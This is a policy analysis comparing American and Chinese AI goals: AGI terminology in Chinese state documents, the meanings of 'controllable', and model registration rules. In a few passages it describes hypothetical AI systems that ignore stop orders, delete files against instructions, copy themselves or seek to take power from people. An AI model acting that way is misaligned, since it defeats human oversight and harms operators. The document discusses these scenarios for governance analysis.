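Comparing Trump's slogans with Chinese plans would make America look less organised than it is. The 2025 order set deadlines, though only for policy documents. Officials had 180 days to write the action plan and 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI. The action plan came out on 23 July, one day after the deadline.

It contains more than 90 policy actions, by the count in Global Government Forum's *US federal government launches action plan to 'win AI race'* (2025). Many are limited tasks for a named agency. For example, the White House wants:

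- the science policy office to ask businesses and the public which federal rules hold back AI
- the standards institute, NIST, to take references to misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its guide to managing AI risks
- the Treasury to explain when employers can pay for AI training tax-free
- a NIST centre to test whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points.

Officials can finish the first three tasks, but the testing has to continue as new models appear. None of the four has a deadline. Some other tasks are also meant to continue, such as regularly updating a comparison of the American security agencies' use of AI with that of their rivals. The comparison gives officials a routine reason to ask for more whenever a rival does better.

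America's AI Action Plan identifies slow adoption, particularly in large, established organisations, as a bottleneck, and calls for a "try-first" culture across industry. China's AI Plus initiative has much the same purpose, but the State Council set adoption percentages for 2027 and 2030. The American plan sets no figure for adoption, so agencies can complete their tasks under it without anyone knowing whether the country has adopted enough AI.

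Some official American texts include restraint. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His own order then told agencies to review the measures taken under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind, as appropriate and lawful, any that conflicted with the policy of dominance. This placed dominance above at least some of the earlier safety policy.

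Trump's administration also has safety policies. The 2025 plan includes research on controlling AI systems and understanding how they work, tests of frontier models for national security risks, and biosecurity. In September 2026 Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation, though he gave no details, and his government agreed to a dialogue with China on superintelligence. ABC News reports that Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures" so that AI "doesn't run away". But Johnson also warned against losing America's edge over China. As he described it, safety measures would have to be compatible with staying ahead of China, so they would limit the goal of dominance only if the two could be reconciled.

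Commercial interests can also limit the pursuit of dominance. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip, a generation behind its best, to approved customers in China, with the government taking a share of the revenue. A government seeking as large a lead as possible in chips would not do this unless it believed that keeping Chinese firms dependent on American chips would do more for that lead in the long run. The decision was closer to the earlier "sliding scale" policy, which aimed to keep the United States only a couple of generations ahead.

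### Chorzempa's comparison

In the DigiChina collection, Martin Chorzempa compares the 15th Five-Year Plan with the American Action Plan. He starts with the usual view that the two countries have opposite strategies. On this view, American labs are racing to AGI with closed models, while Chinese companies follow quickly and focus on spreading open models, which anyone can download. Washington also prefers light regulation, while Beijing runs a huge industrial policy.

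Chorzempa thinks this overlooks how much the plans have in common. Both governments present AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and its spread through the economy, and favour open-source AI despite the safety risks. He notes that the Chinese planners often call for officials to "accelerate" something, which reminds him of the Trump administration's support for people who want AI to advance faster. He thinks the plans differ most on the role of the state. American officials mainly want to remove obstacles for private companies, while Chinese officials want to organise computing power and data nationally and reduce dependence on American suppliers.

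He is persuasive about the means, since the two governments do want many of the same things and sometimes give the same reasons. He also counts 52 references to AI in China's current five-year plan, up from six in the previous one. The increase shows that AI has become much more important to Beijing, but it is not evidence of how much AI Beijing would consider enough.

Chorzempa compares the American phrase about unchallenged dominance with the Chinese one about winning the "strategic initiative". The comparison is weaker as evidence that the two countries have the same end point. Both can have the initiative if it means freedom from foreign pressure, but they can't both dominate. The American phrase is also an epigraph about technology in general, so it is a poor match for a line in the body of a national plan.

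### The case for a real difference

The best evidence for a real difference is what the two governments plan to do to each other. The American plan has sections on countering Chinese influence in international bodies, enforcing chip export controls and closing loopholes in controls on chipmaking equipment. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further in 2024 and recommended a task force to help limit China's "access to and development of" advanced technologies that threaten American security. China's main AI plans contain no comparable measures, although Beijing has used its control of rare earths against foreign manufacturers.

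Chinese leaders also talk about the competition differently. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping said AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They want the United States to put AI safety first and avoid provoking a race, partly because at most one country could win it and people could lose control of the AI.

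But Xi was speaking to a foreign audience, and a country that is behind has good reasons to praise sharing. A country that is ahead naturally aims to stay there, while one that is behind can talk about catching up without saying what it would do next. Where China is already ahead, as in rare earths, it talks more like America and doesn't specify when its advantage would be large enough.

Some of the contrast probably comes from which country is ahead, but not all of it, because a leader can also aim for a fixed margin, as the United States did in its export policy before 2022. On wording alone, the main American goals are more clearly open-ended than China's, which include fixed targets and leave more room for parity.

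American statements may be a less reliable guide to long-term goals than Chinese ones, since a new president can easily cancel an executive order. But administrations of both parties have sought a lead without a stated limit. Sullivan called for the largest possible lead in chips while working for a Democratic president, and a Republican president later made dominance the official policy for AI.

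## What Chinese state documents say about artificial general intelligence

None of China's national AI plans contains anything like the Manhattan Project-style AGI programme that the American commission recommended in 2024. But Chinese officials have used the term 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*) since 2017, and English-speaking analysts disagree about whether it means AGI or something more ordinary. Depending on which reading is right, the Chinese state has either had an official interest in AGI for nine years or hardly mentioned it.

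### One term, two translations

In the Chinese term 通用人工智能, 人工智能 means "artificial intelligence" and 通用 means "general" or "for general use", as opposed to 专用, "for a special use". The term can therefore mean either general-purpose AI, which handles many kinds of task, or AGI, which must also match people at most of them. A chatbot that drafts letters, translates contracts and writes mediocre code is general-purpose AI, but it isn't AGI.

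William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think the distinction between the Chinese term and "AGI" is a distraction. In an interview with Mercy Kuo for The Diplomat, they trace the Chinese term to the researcher Pei Wang, who proposed it for the same concept that his colleague Ben Goertzel was popularising as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel later said he preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared people would misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang's team has studied thousands of Chinese documents on AI and reports that writers use the two terms interchangeably, often putting "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

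This is good evidence of how Chinese scientists use the term, but it doesn't establish what ministry drafters mean by it. Chinese philosophers also see the ambiguity. Yan Hongxiu, in *论通用人工智能之“通”*, distinguishes between "general" meaning not confined to one field and "general" meaning similar to human intelligence. Liu Yongmou, in *通用人工智能的复杂面孔*, complains that technical writers neither define the term consistently nor agree on how to measure it.

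The context therefore has to decide. It helps to know what the drafters contrast the term with, what tasks they list around it, and how officials explained it afterwards. These are the main state texts, in deliberately literal translations:

| Date | Text | Chinese | Literal translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 2017 plan | 数据驱动的通用人工智能数学模型与理论 | Data-driven mathematical models and theory of general AI |
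| April 2023 | Politburo readout | 要重视通用人工智能发展 | Attach importance to the development of general AI |
| May 2023 | City of Beijing's measures | 探索通用人工智能新路径 | Explore new paths for general AI |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | 探索通用人工智能发展路径 | Explore development paths for general AI |

### A research topic in the 2017 plan

CSET has claimed that China announced in the 2017 plan that it intended to create AGI. An online essay denies in its title that building AGI was one of the plan's goals. According to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a 2026 forum discussion, the essay argues that "general-purpose artificial intelligence" is the better translation of the Chinese phrase. The participant who recommends the essay still considers the phrase "genuinely ambiguous".

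The plan's wording supports the essay's conclusion, perhaps more firmly than it supports the argument about translation. Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, points out that the term appears only once, in passing. It is the last of five items under "big-data intelligence" in a box of basic theory topics. The other four include cognitive computing based on language and images, and decision-making with incomplete information.

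The plan's main text lists big-data intelligence among theories with clear practical uses. A separate group covers ideas that might change the whole field, such as brain-inspired and quantum computing. The drafters would probably have put AGI in this second group if they had seen it as the main goal. AGI is also missing from the five priorities for AI that China's State Council names at the start of the plan, and from the milestones for 2020, 2025 and 2030.

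More importantly, the State Council asked only for mathematical models and theory in 2017. A government can fund research on the theory of nuclear fusion without planning to build a power station. So the State Council did not set a goal of building AGI that year, even if "AGI" is the right translation.

CSET looked for evidence of Chinese intent in scientific papers from 2018 to 2022. Most were about routine applications, but a significant number dealt with technologies that might lead to AGI. This shows that some Chinese scientists took AGI seriously, but it can't show that the State Council had told them to build it.

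The drafters also wanted AI with "strong generalisation capabilities" (强泛化能力). In machine learning, generalisation is the ability to perform well on data that a system did not see in training, and even narrow systems such as spam filters need some of it. Some readers nonetheless take the phrase as another sign of AGI.

### The Politburo's sentence and the People's Daily's explanation

On 28 April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Party's Politburo promoted general AI in a meeting readout for the first time. The meeting was about the economy, according to Xinhua's *Xi presides over meeting on economic work* (2023). Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* quotes the key sentence from the Chinese readout, which called on officials to attach importance to developing general AI, create an environment for innovation, and attach importance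 to preventing risks.

The verb 重视 ("attach importance to") commits the Politburo to little, and the Politburo used it for the risks as well as the technology. The previous sentence in the Politburo's statement was about electric cars, charging points and the power grid, so the leadership was probably thinking of general AI as a promising industry. The meeting was one of the Politburo's regular meetings on the economy, though Chan at one point calls it a study session. A study session devoted to general AI would have been a stronger signal.

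From the start, readers interpreted the term in different ways. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* translated it as AGI, which the newspaper described as a more powerful version of current AI. On the same day, the Chinese broker Zheshang Securities (2023) told clients in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注？* that it mainly meant machines that think like people and do many kinds of work, which combines both senses. The state-run Economic Daily, as Heide reports, defined it as an AI system with "universality, autonomy, creativity, and learning capability". An AI far below human level could have a little of each of these qualities.

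The People's Daily then published an explanation titled "重视通用人工智能发展", which Chan quotes at length. It contrasts general AI with specialised AI (专用人工智能), which can complete only particular tasks with a particular set of algorithms. General AI can take in text, images and speech, and draw on relevant experience when it meets a new task. Chan concludes that the Politburo meant something more like general-purpose AI than AGI as Americans understand it.

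He is right about the contrast, but he plays down the author's further statement that general AI is "also known as strong AI" (又称强人工智能) and can infer one thing from another as people do (像人一样举一反三). Calling AI "strong" claims much more than calling it "general-purpose". *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, 2021) uses the same Chinese words for AGI and lists uncontrollable self-awareness among AGI's dangers. Gao Wen, one of the paper's authors, had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018.

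The People's Daily passage probably means that general AI works in a human-like way, with no stated level of performance. A machine might generalise from experience as people do and still be worse than them at most jobs. The passage's example, a system that combines text, images and speech, would have been unremarkable by 2026. So under this official explanation, the fullest one available, general AI is easier to achieve than AGI, but it is still more than a chatbot with many uses.

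### Cities, ministries and competitions

Within weeks of the Politburo meeting, Beijing's city government published measures to promote general AI. According to Heide, officials planned to pool and subsidise computing power for teams building large models. They also set up a data partnership with nine initial members and wanted independent bodies to develop tests for models. Models that could sway public opinion on a large scale would need a security assessment.

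Chan finds that the city's officials use "general AI" and "AI" almost interchangeably. This is a fair reading of the parts about computing power and data, which any large model needs. The part about "new paths" is harder to read this way, because the city wanted research on embodied AI, which acts through robots or simulated bodies, and on systems modelled on the brain. Officials would have had less reason to ask for these alternatives if they only wanted better chatbots.

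The city had also backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), whose purpose is clearer. It opened in 2020 with support from the science and education ministries, under the computer scientist Song-Chun Zhu, who had returned from the University of California, Los Angeles. Its task was to build "general intelligent agents" with people's core cognitive abilities. Here the term means AGI in much the American sense. According to the institute's own booklet, BIGAI and Peking University created a national key laboratory for general AI in 2023, and Zhu started a training scheme with the education ministry's support. In 2024 the institute unveiled a virtual little girl called Tong Tong, which it describes as the world's first general intelligent agent. The city government's annual work report mentioned her.

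At the other extreme, Inner Mongolia hosted a general AI competition called the "Tongzhi Cup" in the city of Ulanqab in December 2023, with more than 120 companies taking part. Days later, Anhui province held a similar contest with over 300 teams, linked to a three-year plan for "general AI", and offered subsidies to winners who set up there. Both were competitions in *applying* general AI, and companies can't apply something that doesn't exist yet, so the organisers must have meant models already on the market.

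The Politburo's sentence probably explains some of this enthusiasm. After 2017, supporting AI was how mayors showed that they were following the national plan. In 2023, a local government could show that it was following the Politburo by adding 通用 ("general") to the name of its AI programme. The number of local documents that use the term is therefore poor evidence of how many local governments want AGI, and even poorer evidence of what the central government wants.

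Interest in AGI seems to have cooled fairly quickly at the national level. ChinaTalk, a newsletter quoted by the American think-tank AEI, reported that some delegates to the national legislature had cheered for an AGI "moonshot" in 2023, but by the annual session in 2024 most saw AGI as a distant goal, detached from China's economic reality. Some local governments kept pursuing AGI. In April 2025 Shanghai published a notice on AGI research that divided the subject into embodied, scientific, spatial, group and brain-inspired intelligence.

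### Two national texts from 2025

Neither of the main national statements on AI in 2025 made AGI a goal. Chan observes that Xi Jinping did not mention it at the Politburo's study session on AI that April. According to the official readout, Xi called for China to get ahead and win an advantage in AI, but said it must first make breakthroughs in basic theory, methods and tools. He also admitted to weaknesses in basic theory and core technologies. This is a call for frontier research, which a country can do without aiming for AGI.

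AI Plus, which followed in August, contains no direct reference to AGI either, according to Chan. The Chinese text supports this where a national goal would normally appear, since 通用人工智能 (AGI) is absent from the opening statement of purpose and from the steps for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The adoption targets do include 智能体, "intelligent agents". Agents may well become a route to AGI, but a company that uses one to process invoices counts towards the 90 per cent target just as much as a laboratory that uses one to do research.

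The industry ministry's readout of a June 2025 meeting on Xi's instructions shows how easily translation can blur the difference between general-purpose models and AGI. The ministry wanted a coordinated approach to 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models) and 行业专用大模型 (large models for particular industries). The pairing of 通用 with 专用 ("specialized") leaves little doubt that 通用 means "general-purpose" here. A steelmaker could choose a general model or one built for the steel industry, and neither choice has much to do with AGI.

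### Twelve characters in the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 uses the term again. It encourages innovation in multimodal systems (which handle text, images and sound), agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence, then adds 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. That is true only if 通用人工智能, the term also used in 2017, meant something else then.

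Johanna Costigan, a contributor to the DigiChina collection, translates the term as "general-purpose" AI and thinks it refers to the tool's uses, not to human-like intelligence. This reading is hard to reconcile with the rest of the clause, which is about exploring a path to such AI, because general-purpose models had already been on sale in China for years. The drafters separately call for developing "general-purpose large models" alongside models for particular industries.

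The Chinese grammar gives her case some support, though. Most English versions have China exploring paths "towards" AGI, but the Chinese has no word for "towards", and the phrase 发展路径 can also mean the way something develops. The drafters might have meant that researchers should work out how general AI, some of which already exists, should develop from here. AGI, in the loose sense of something well beyond present systems, still seems the more likely meaning, because the city of Beijing had used nearly the same words in 2023 for research on alternatives to existing models. But even on that reading, the clause does not state a plan to build AGI.

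The later texts of 2026 give little sign that officials turned the clause into a programme. In April, Chan told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI" but to use AI as a powerful technology. In July, Xi again stressed open-source AI and AI as a public good in his speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The Chongqing municipal government's AI plan for 2026–2030 doesn't include AGI in its headline goals, which are the 90 per cent adoption rate and an intelligent economy with core industries worth more than 250 billion yuan. This is only one city's plan, but Chongqing tends to run ahead of national targets.

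### Is AGI central to Beijing's strategy?

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published by the Jamestown Foundation in October 2025, five months before the new five-year plan, makes the most forceful case that AGI is a goal of the Chinese state. Jamestown, a Washington think-tank, describes a steady progression. The State Council made general intelligence a long-term research direction in 2017, and in 2018 Xi called on scientists to venture into the "uncharted zones" (无人区) of AI. Local governments then experimented, until AI Plus tied AGI to national modernisation. Jamestown argues that analysts who contrast AGI with practical applications have misunderstood the strategy, because Beijing wants applications for growth and political legitimacy as well as frontier research to free China from foreign technology.

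The argument that a government can want both, and need not choose, is persuasive. Jamestown's local evidence is also solid. Ministries support BIGAI, and its founder wants to build a machine with human cognitive abilities.

The case is weakest where it moves from general capabilities to AGI. Jamestown treats the adoption targets for smart devices and agents as an "applied AGI" benchmark, and the industry ministry's general-purpose models as a sign that AGI had entered national industrial strategy. By this standard, sales of phones with AI assistants count as progress toward an AGI target. Jamestown concedes that Xi did not use the term in 2018 but believes his speech presupposed AGI ambitions, and it reads his 2025 speech as a "tacit endorsement". Xi could have used the term in 2025, since the Politburo had used it publicly in 2023. Another piece of evidence, a declaration that AGI is certain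 to arrive, comes from the head of Alibaba, who doesn't speak for the Party.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, reads the 2026 clause very differently. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) describes the wording as "deliberately cautious", since exploring paths to AGI doesn't imply that it will arrive soon or that the drafters are confident in one approach. Concordia also notes that the drafters list several technologies and want industry-specific models as well as general ones, so they aren't relying only on making large models larger. Much of the plan's language on AI comes almost word for word from AI Plus, which is mainly about applications.

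Costigan reaches a similar conclusion by comparing the five-year plan, which contains the clause, with Premier Li Qiang's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year and doesn't mention AGI. She infers that Beijing considers AGI worth researching but not urgent, and wants companies to get what they can from existing AI in the meantime. In *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, a commentary for Caixin, Chen (2026) likewise finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued".

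Concordia's reading is weakest where it relies on the word "explore" (探索), which Chinese officials use for many kinds of new project, including expensive and ambitious ones. Paul Triolo, writing in the same DigiChina collection as Costigan, notes that the five-year plan also calls for exploring the construction of ultra-large computing clusters.

Costigan argues that the Chinese term does not really mean AGI, but then uses the clause as evidence of Beijing's attitude to AGI. If she is right about the translation, the clause is not evidence about AGI and the work report's omission of the term is weaker evidence than she thinks, so her conclusion about Beijing's priorities has less support.

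The plan was a partial test of these views, and neither fully matched it. The term's reappearance fits Jamestown's argument better than that of Chan, who had written a month earlier of the "missing AGI" in Chinese policy. But Jamestown had called AGI a top-priority project and expected more prescriptive targets, including targets for model capabilities. A top priority would normally get more than the half sentence AGI receives, since the plan is detailed enough to include figures for nursery places and forest cover. On the texts alone, the cautious reading is better, mainly because the drafters attached nothing to the clause that would oblige anyone to deliver AGI.

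### An open-ended subject and a modest commitment

Judged by the five questions, the clause "explore development paths" sets no level of AI that would be enough and no date of its own, though the plan ends in 2030. It mentions no rival and doesn't require China to be first, so the goal isn't relative. The clause doesn't state what should come afterward. It ranks below the plan's general purposes, as everything else in the plan does, and below the plan's general requirements on AI safety.

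The clause is open-ended by the usual test, because researchers who find one path can always look for a better one. But the lack of an upper limit or deadline for AGI would be an odd reason to conclude that China is more ambitious about it than about the adoption of AI devices, which has both.

The five questions cover the content of a goal but not how committed a government is to it. Suppose a health ministry employs two researchers to "explore ways of extending human life". That goal is open-ended because no lifespan is long enough to complete it, but it costs only two salaries and the minister may forget about it. The same ministry might also promise to build 40 clinics by 2028, a bounded goal that could take up half its budget. A reader couldn't judge which goal mattered more to the ministry just by checking whether each had an end point.

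Signs of commitment in a state document include its choice of verb, the money it assigns, and whether it names someone responsible for failure. By these measures, Chinese statements about general AI have not clearly become more committed. The State Council asked scientists to research a theory in 2017, the Politburo asked officials to attach importance to the technology in 2023, and the five-year plan called for exploration in 2026. The plan carries more authority than the State Council's 2017 request, but its verb is arguably weaker than the Politburo's.

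A participant in *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* makes the opposite case. Five-year plans affect the promotion of provincial leaders, he argues, so even a short mention will commit resources in a way that the 2017 plan did not. This is reasonable for targets that the Party can check, such as tree planting. Exploring general AI is harder to check, because any governor with a university in the province can claim to be doing it.

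However, a goal that is modestly worded at first may later become more ambitious. In his October 2017 report to the Party Congress, Xi called for China to "explore" building free-trade ports, without naming a place or date. Six months later he announced that the island of Hainan would become one, and in December 2025 the government put the entire island under a separate customs regime.

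## What Chinese officials mean by safe and controllable AI

The 15th Five-Year Plan's clause on general AI is subject to the plan's general safety requirements, and in 2017 the State Council told officials to keep AI within safe and controllable limits. If such requirements could halt development, they would limit China's AI goals even where the goals themselves are open-ended. Whether the requirements could halt development depends largely on what Chinese officials mean by 可控 (*kekong*), "controllable", which they use in three different ways.

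### Three kinds of control

The meaning closest to AI safety research is human control, the ability of people to direct an AI system and stop it. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* cites the industry minister, Li Lecheng, who told reporters in March 2026 that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people". An expert committee set up by the science ministry had already specified in its ethical norms of September 2021 that people should be able to refuse an AI service, leave an interaction with AI whenever they like, and halt a system's operation at any time.

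A second meaning is national control of technology, usually written 自主可控, "independent and controllable". Xi Jinping used the phrase at the Politburo's study session in April 2025, when he called for an independent and controllable system of basic AI hardware and software. He had just told officials to concentrate on high-end chips and basic software, so the danger he had in mind was a foreign government cutting off supplies rather than a machine disobeying its operators.

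Officials also use the word for state supervision of content and its social effects. In November 2022 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued rules for software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. Providers must have "safe and controllable technical safeguards" (安全可控的技术保障措施). The same sentence requires them to register users, review their algorithms and check what they publish. It also covers fraud and personal data, but it mainly concerns what a service shows the public.

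| | Who controls what? | Example of a failure | Usual effect on development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control | People control AI systems | An AI agent ignores an order to stop | Delays a system until people can control it |
| National control | China controls its chips and software | A foreign supplier stops selling chips | Speeds up work on Chinese alternatives |
| Content control | The state supervises what AI tells the public | A chatbot spreads banned political material | Delays public release |

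### Why the meaning matters

The word "controllable" appears twice in an English translation of Xi's April 2025 remarks, with different meanings. In one place, after a passage on laws, ethics and emergency response, Xi says he wants AI to be "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控). In the other, he is calling for Chinese chips and software, which is an instruction to build more and faster. Counting both as safety statements makes the speech look more cautious than it was.

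The phrase 安全可控, which can be translated as "safe and controllable" or "secure and controllable", has caused this kind of confusion before. In September 2014 China's banking regulator told banks that at least 75 per cent of the information technology they used should be "secure and controllable" by 2019. Foreign suppliers took this as pressure on banks to buy Chinese products and complained until the authorities suspended the detailed rules in 2015.

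The 2017 AI plan then used the same four characters for AI applications. In the translation by Creemers and colleagues, officials are to ensure that China occupies the "technological commanding heights" and that "applications are secure and controllable". That sentence doesn't specify which kind of control is meant. A clearer passage earlier in the plan lists possible harm to jobs, privacy, legal principles and international relations before calling for the "safe, reliable, and controllable development of AI", so it is about AI's effects on people and society. Both "safe" and "secure" translate 安全, which covers protection from accidents as well as from enemies.

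Confusing content control with human control can mislead in the same way. A chatbot that avoids every banned subject could pass a content test, but an agent version of it could still delete a company's files against orders. Chongqing's only two binding AI targets are both about content, which readers would probably not expect if they heard only that the city had "binding safety targets".

Li's remark in March 2026 was plainly about people controlling AI, so it would be wrong to dismiss every mention of control as protectionism or censorship. The meanings also overlap, since an official who worries about hidden access in foreign chips will see Chinese chips as a safety measure. Drafters may also like a phrase that several ministries can support for different reasons. The instructions to officials in the surrounding text are usually the best guide to which meaning is intended.

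### Statements on human control since 2017

The 2017 plan says little about people losing control of machines. It sets a goal for China to have "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by 2025, but doesn't specify which capabilities or what they should control.

Official language became more definite in October 2023, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles addressed to other countries. It calls for AI to always remain under human control and for a system of testing and assessment based on levels of risk. It also opposes obstructing other countries' AI development through technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures, by which Beijing chiefly means American export controls. Calling for stricter control of AI systems and freer trade in AI technology is consistent, but it also suited China, which had just lost access to the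 best chips.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and one of the Party's seven top leaders, warned against disorderly AI competition between countries. He called the likely result a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also said that a driver can't step on the accelerator with confidence if the brakes aren't under control.

The most detailed descriptions of losing control of AI come from technical bodies. In September 2024 a national standards committee for cybersecurity published an AI Safety Governance Framework, which describes how a future system could acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and try to take power from people. The second version, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its main principles. Both versions are guidance that companies are not legally required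 to follow.

The five-year plan has far more authority, and safety appears in several of its sections. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*, treats this as a clear advance on the previous plan, which mentioned safety technology only once, briefly. The new plan calls for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with safety monitoring, early warning and emergency response, in words close to those Xi used in April 2025. But the only concrete dangers it names are "data abuse, deepfakes, and privacy breaches", none of which involves an AI system escaping human control.

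So loss of control is described most fully in the texts with the least force and only vaguely in those with the most. The planners may have had a sensible reason to be vague, since Concordia points out that general wording will hold up better over five years than a list of particular risks. It also lets officials decide later how seriously to take loss of control.

The same plan shows that Chinese policy combines several kinds of control. The Star's *China's five-year plan emphasises 'orderly' AI development amid global tech volatility*, a report on the draft, quotes a passage about using AI in "security governance" to improve early warning, command and "immediate response". In that passage, AI is a tool the state uses to control events. Elsewhere, the drafters call for Chinese chips and for rules that define the responsibilities of AI developers, operators and users.

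Premier Li Qiang's work report in March 2026 was the first such report to call for better AI governance, and the planning commission promised to speed up work on a framework for preventing and controlling AI risks. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, China again called for AI to be "secure and controllable", according to Xinhua's *China unveils roadmap for AI, NEV industrial upgrading* (2026). Here the phrase probably meant human control, because it followed a call for greater awareness of risk.

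### Does control limit the goal?

Officials could treat human control as a limit on AI development or only as a condition for it. Suppose a city allows towers of any height as long as everyone inside can escape a fire. The builder of a ten-storey tower can meet this condition by adding a staircase. But if nobody knows how to evacuate a 300-storey tower, the rule also limits height until someone finds out. How strictly it does so depends on whether the inspector demands proof or accepts the builder's word.

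Companies can mostly meet a requirement for human control of today's AI with monitoring and an off switch, but more capable systems might be different. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. If he is right, Li Lecheng's remark, read strictly, would forbid China from building one. Li didn't draw that conclusion, and it seems no other senior Chinese official has either.

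Ding's comparison with a car supports the milder reading. He described brakes as letting a driver go faster, so in his view investing in safety is partly a way to speed up development. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, likewise give equal weight to development and safety (发展和安全并重), which leaves officials without guidance when the two conflict.

The best evidence for a real limit is a study guide for Party cadres on the Central Committee's reform decision of July 2024. It told them that China should give up unrestrained growth that sacrifices safety, and that AI must always be controllable because the fate of humanity depends on it. This ranks safety above growth. But a study guide explains policy and doesn't create it, and this one didn't explain how to tell when growth had begun to sacrifice safety.

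None of these official texts specifies a capability level or test result at which developers must slow down or stop. An obscure ministry notice might, but a threshold that mattered to national policy would probably appear in a more prominent document. The right to halt a system in the 2021 norms applies to systems already running, and using it would not prevent developers from training more powerful ones.

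The nearest thing to a stopping point is a risk framework from outside the government. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published it with Concordia in July 2025 for developers of the most advanced models. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings, and "red lines", beyond which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The framework is voluntary, and the State Council has not adopted it. Still, it shows that Chinese researchers can write such a rule and that a state-backed institute may publish one.

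In official statements, Chinese officials rank human control above the country's AI goals, but for now it is mainly a condition on pursuing those goals rather than a stopping point. The American plans that call for dominance don't name a stopping point either.

### What registration and security assessment hold back

China has legally binding rules that can keep an AI product off the market, including two procedures that English-language reports often treat as one.

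One is the algorithm registry, which began in March 2022 with rules on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which videos or news items to show people. Under those rules, a provider whose algorithm could influence public opinion must file its details within ten working days of starting the service, so the filing gives officials information about the algorithm but doesn't delay the launch. The Star instead describes registration as something providers must complete before their services reach the public.

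The other procedure covers generative AI. A company that offers the public a service able to shape opinion or mobilise people must register and also carry out a security assessment. The published rules don't plainly require it to wait for permission, but regulators have treated registration as approval to launch. Baidu, a Chinese search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and at first admitted only users from a waiting list. It opened the chatbot to everyone on 31 August, after regulators had cleared it.

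Baidu announced a better model in June, while most of the public was still waiting for the chatbot. The rules allow work on new models to continue in the meantime, because they exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory could train the world's most capable model and use it internally without having to register it under these rules.

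A technical standard from February 2024 shows what the security assessment looks for. The same committee that wrote the safety framework listed 31 risks, in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system
- discrimination
- commercial violations, such as stealing trade secrets
- violations of individuals' rights, including privacy
- inaccurate or unreliable answers where accuracy matters most, as in medicine.

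None of the 31 risks is an AI system escaping human control. A company has to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers in a sample must pass. The model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5 per cent of a separate set it ought to answer, so a company can't pass with a chatbot that refuses to discuss anything difficult. Developers must reject a source of training data if more than 5 per cent of it is illegal or harmful. Chongqing's two binding targets closely resemble these figures. A national standard with a similar list took effect in November 2025.

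The procedures can be a burden, especially for a small company that has to prepare thousands of test questions. They also give regulators practice in testing models, which could help if they later decide to test for more dangerous abilities. Regulators can already order a company to suspend a service if it refuses to correct serious problems. But the procedures only hold back the release of unsuitable products. They don't limit how capable Chinese AI may become.

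They also don't block many products permanently. By the end of March 2025 the Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 generative AI services, and local regulators have kept adding a few at a time. For example, the financial news outlet Yicai carried headlines about three new services in Shanghai at the start of June 2026 and two in Beijing in July.

In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary for Caixin, Abiri proposes that China and the United States next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. China has more experience with such requirements than most countries, though mainly with rules about content.

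### One dialogue with two names

China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI, but they did not agree on what to call it. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said both sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording". The ministry continued to use its own wording, and a spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the talks the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". In November, Caixin called them 中美人工智能对话, the "China–US AI dialogue".

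The American name reflects the Trump administration's broad use of the term and does not mean that the two governments are negotiating limits on AI far beyond human ability. Both governments say the talks are about AI's risks and benefits. They also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

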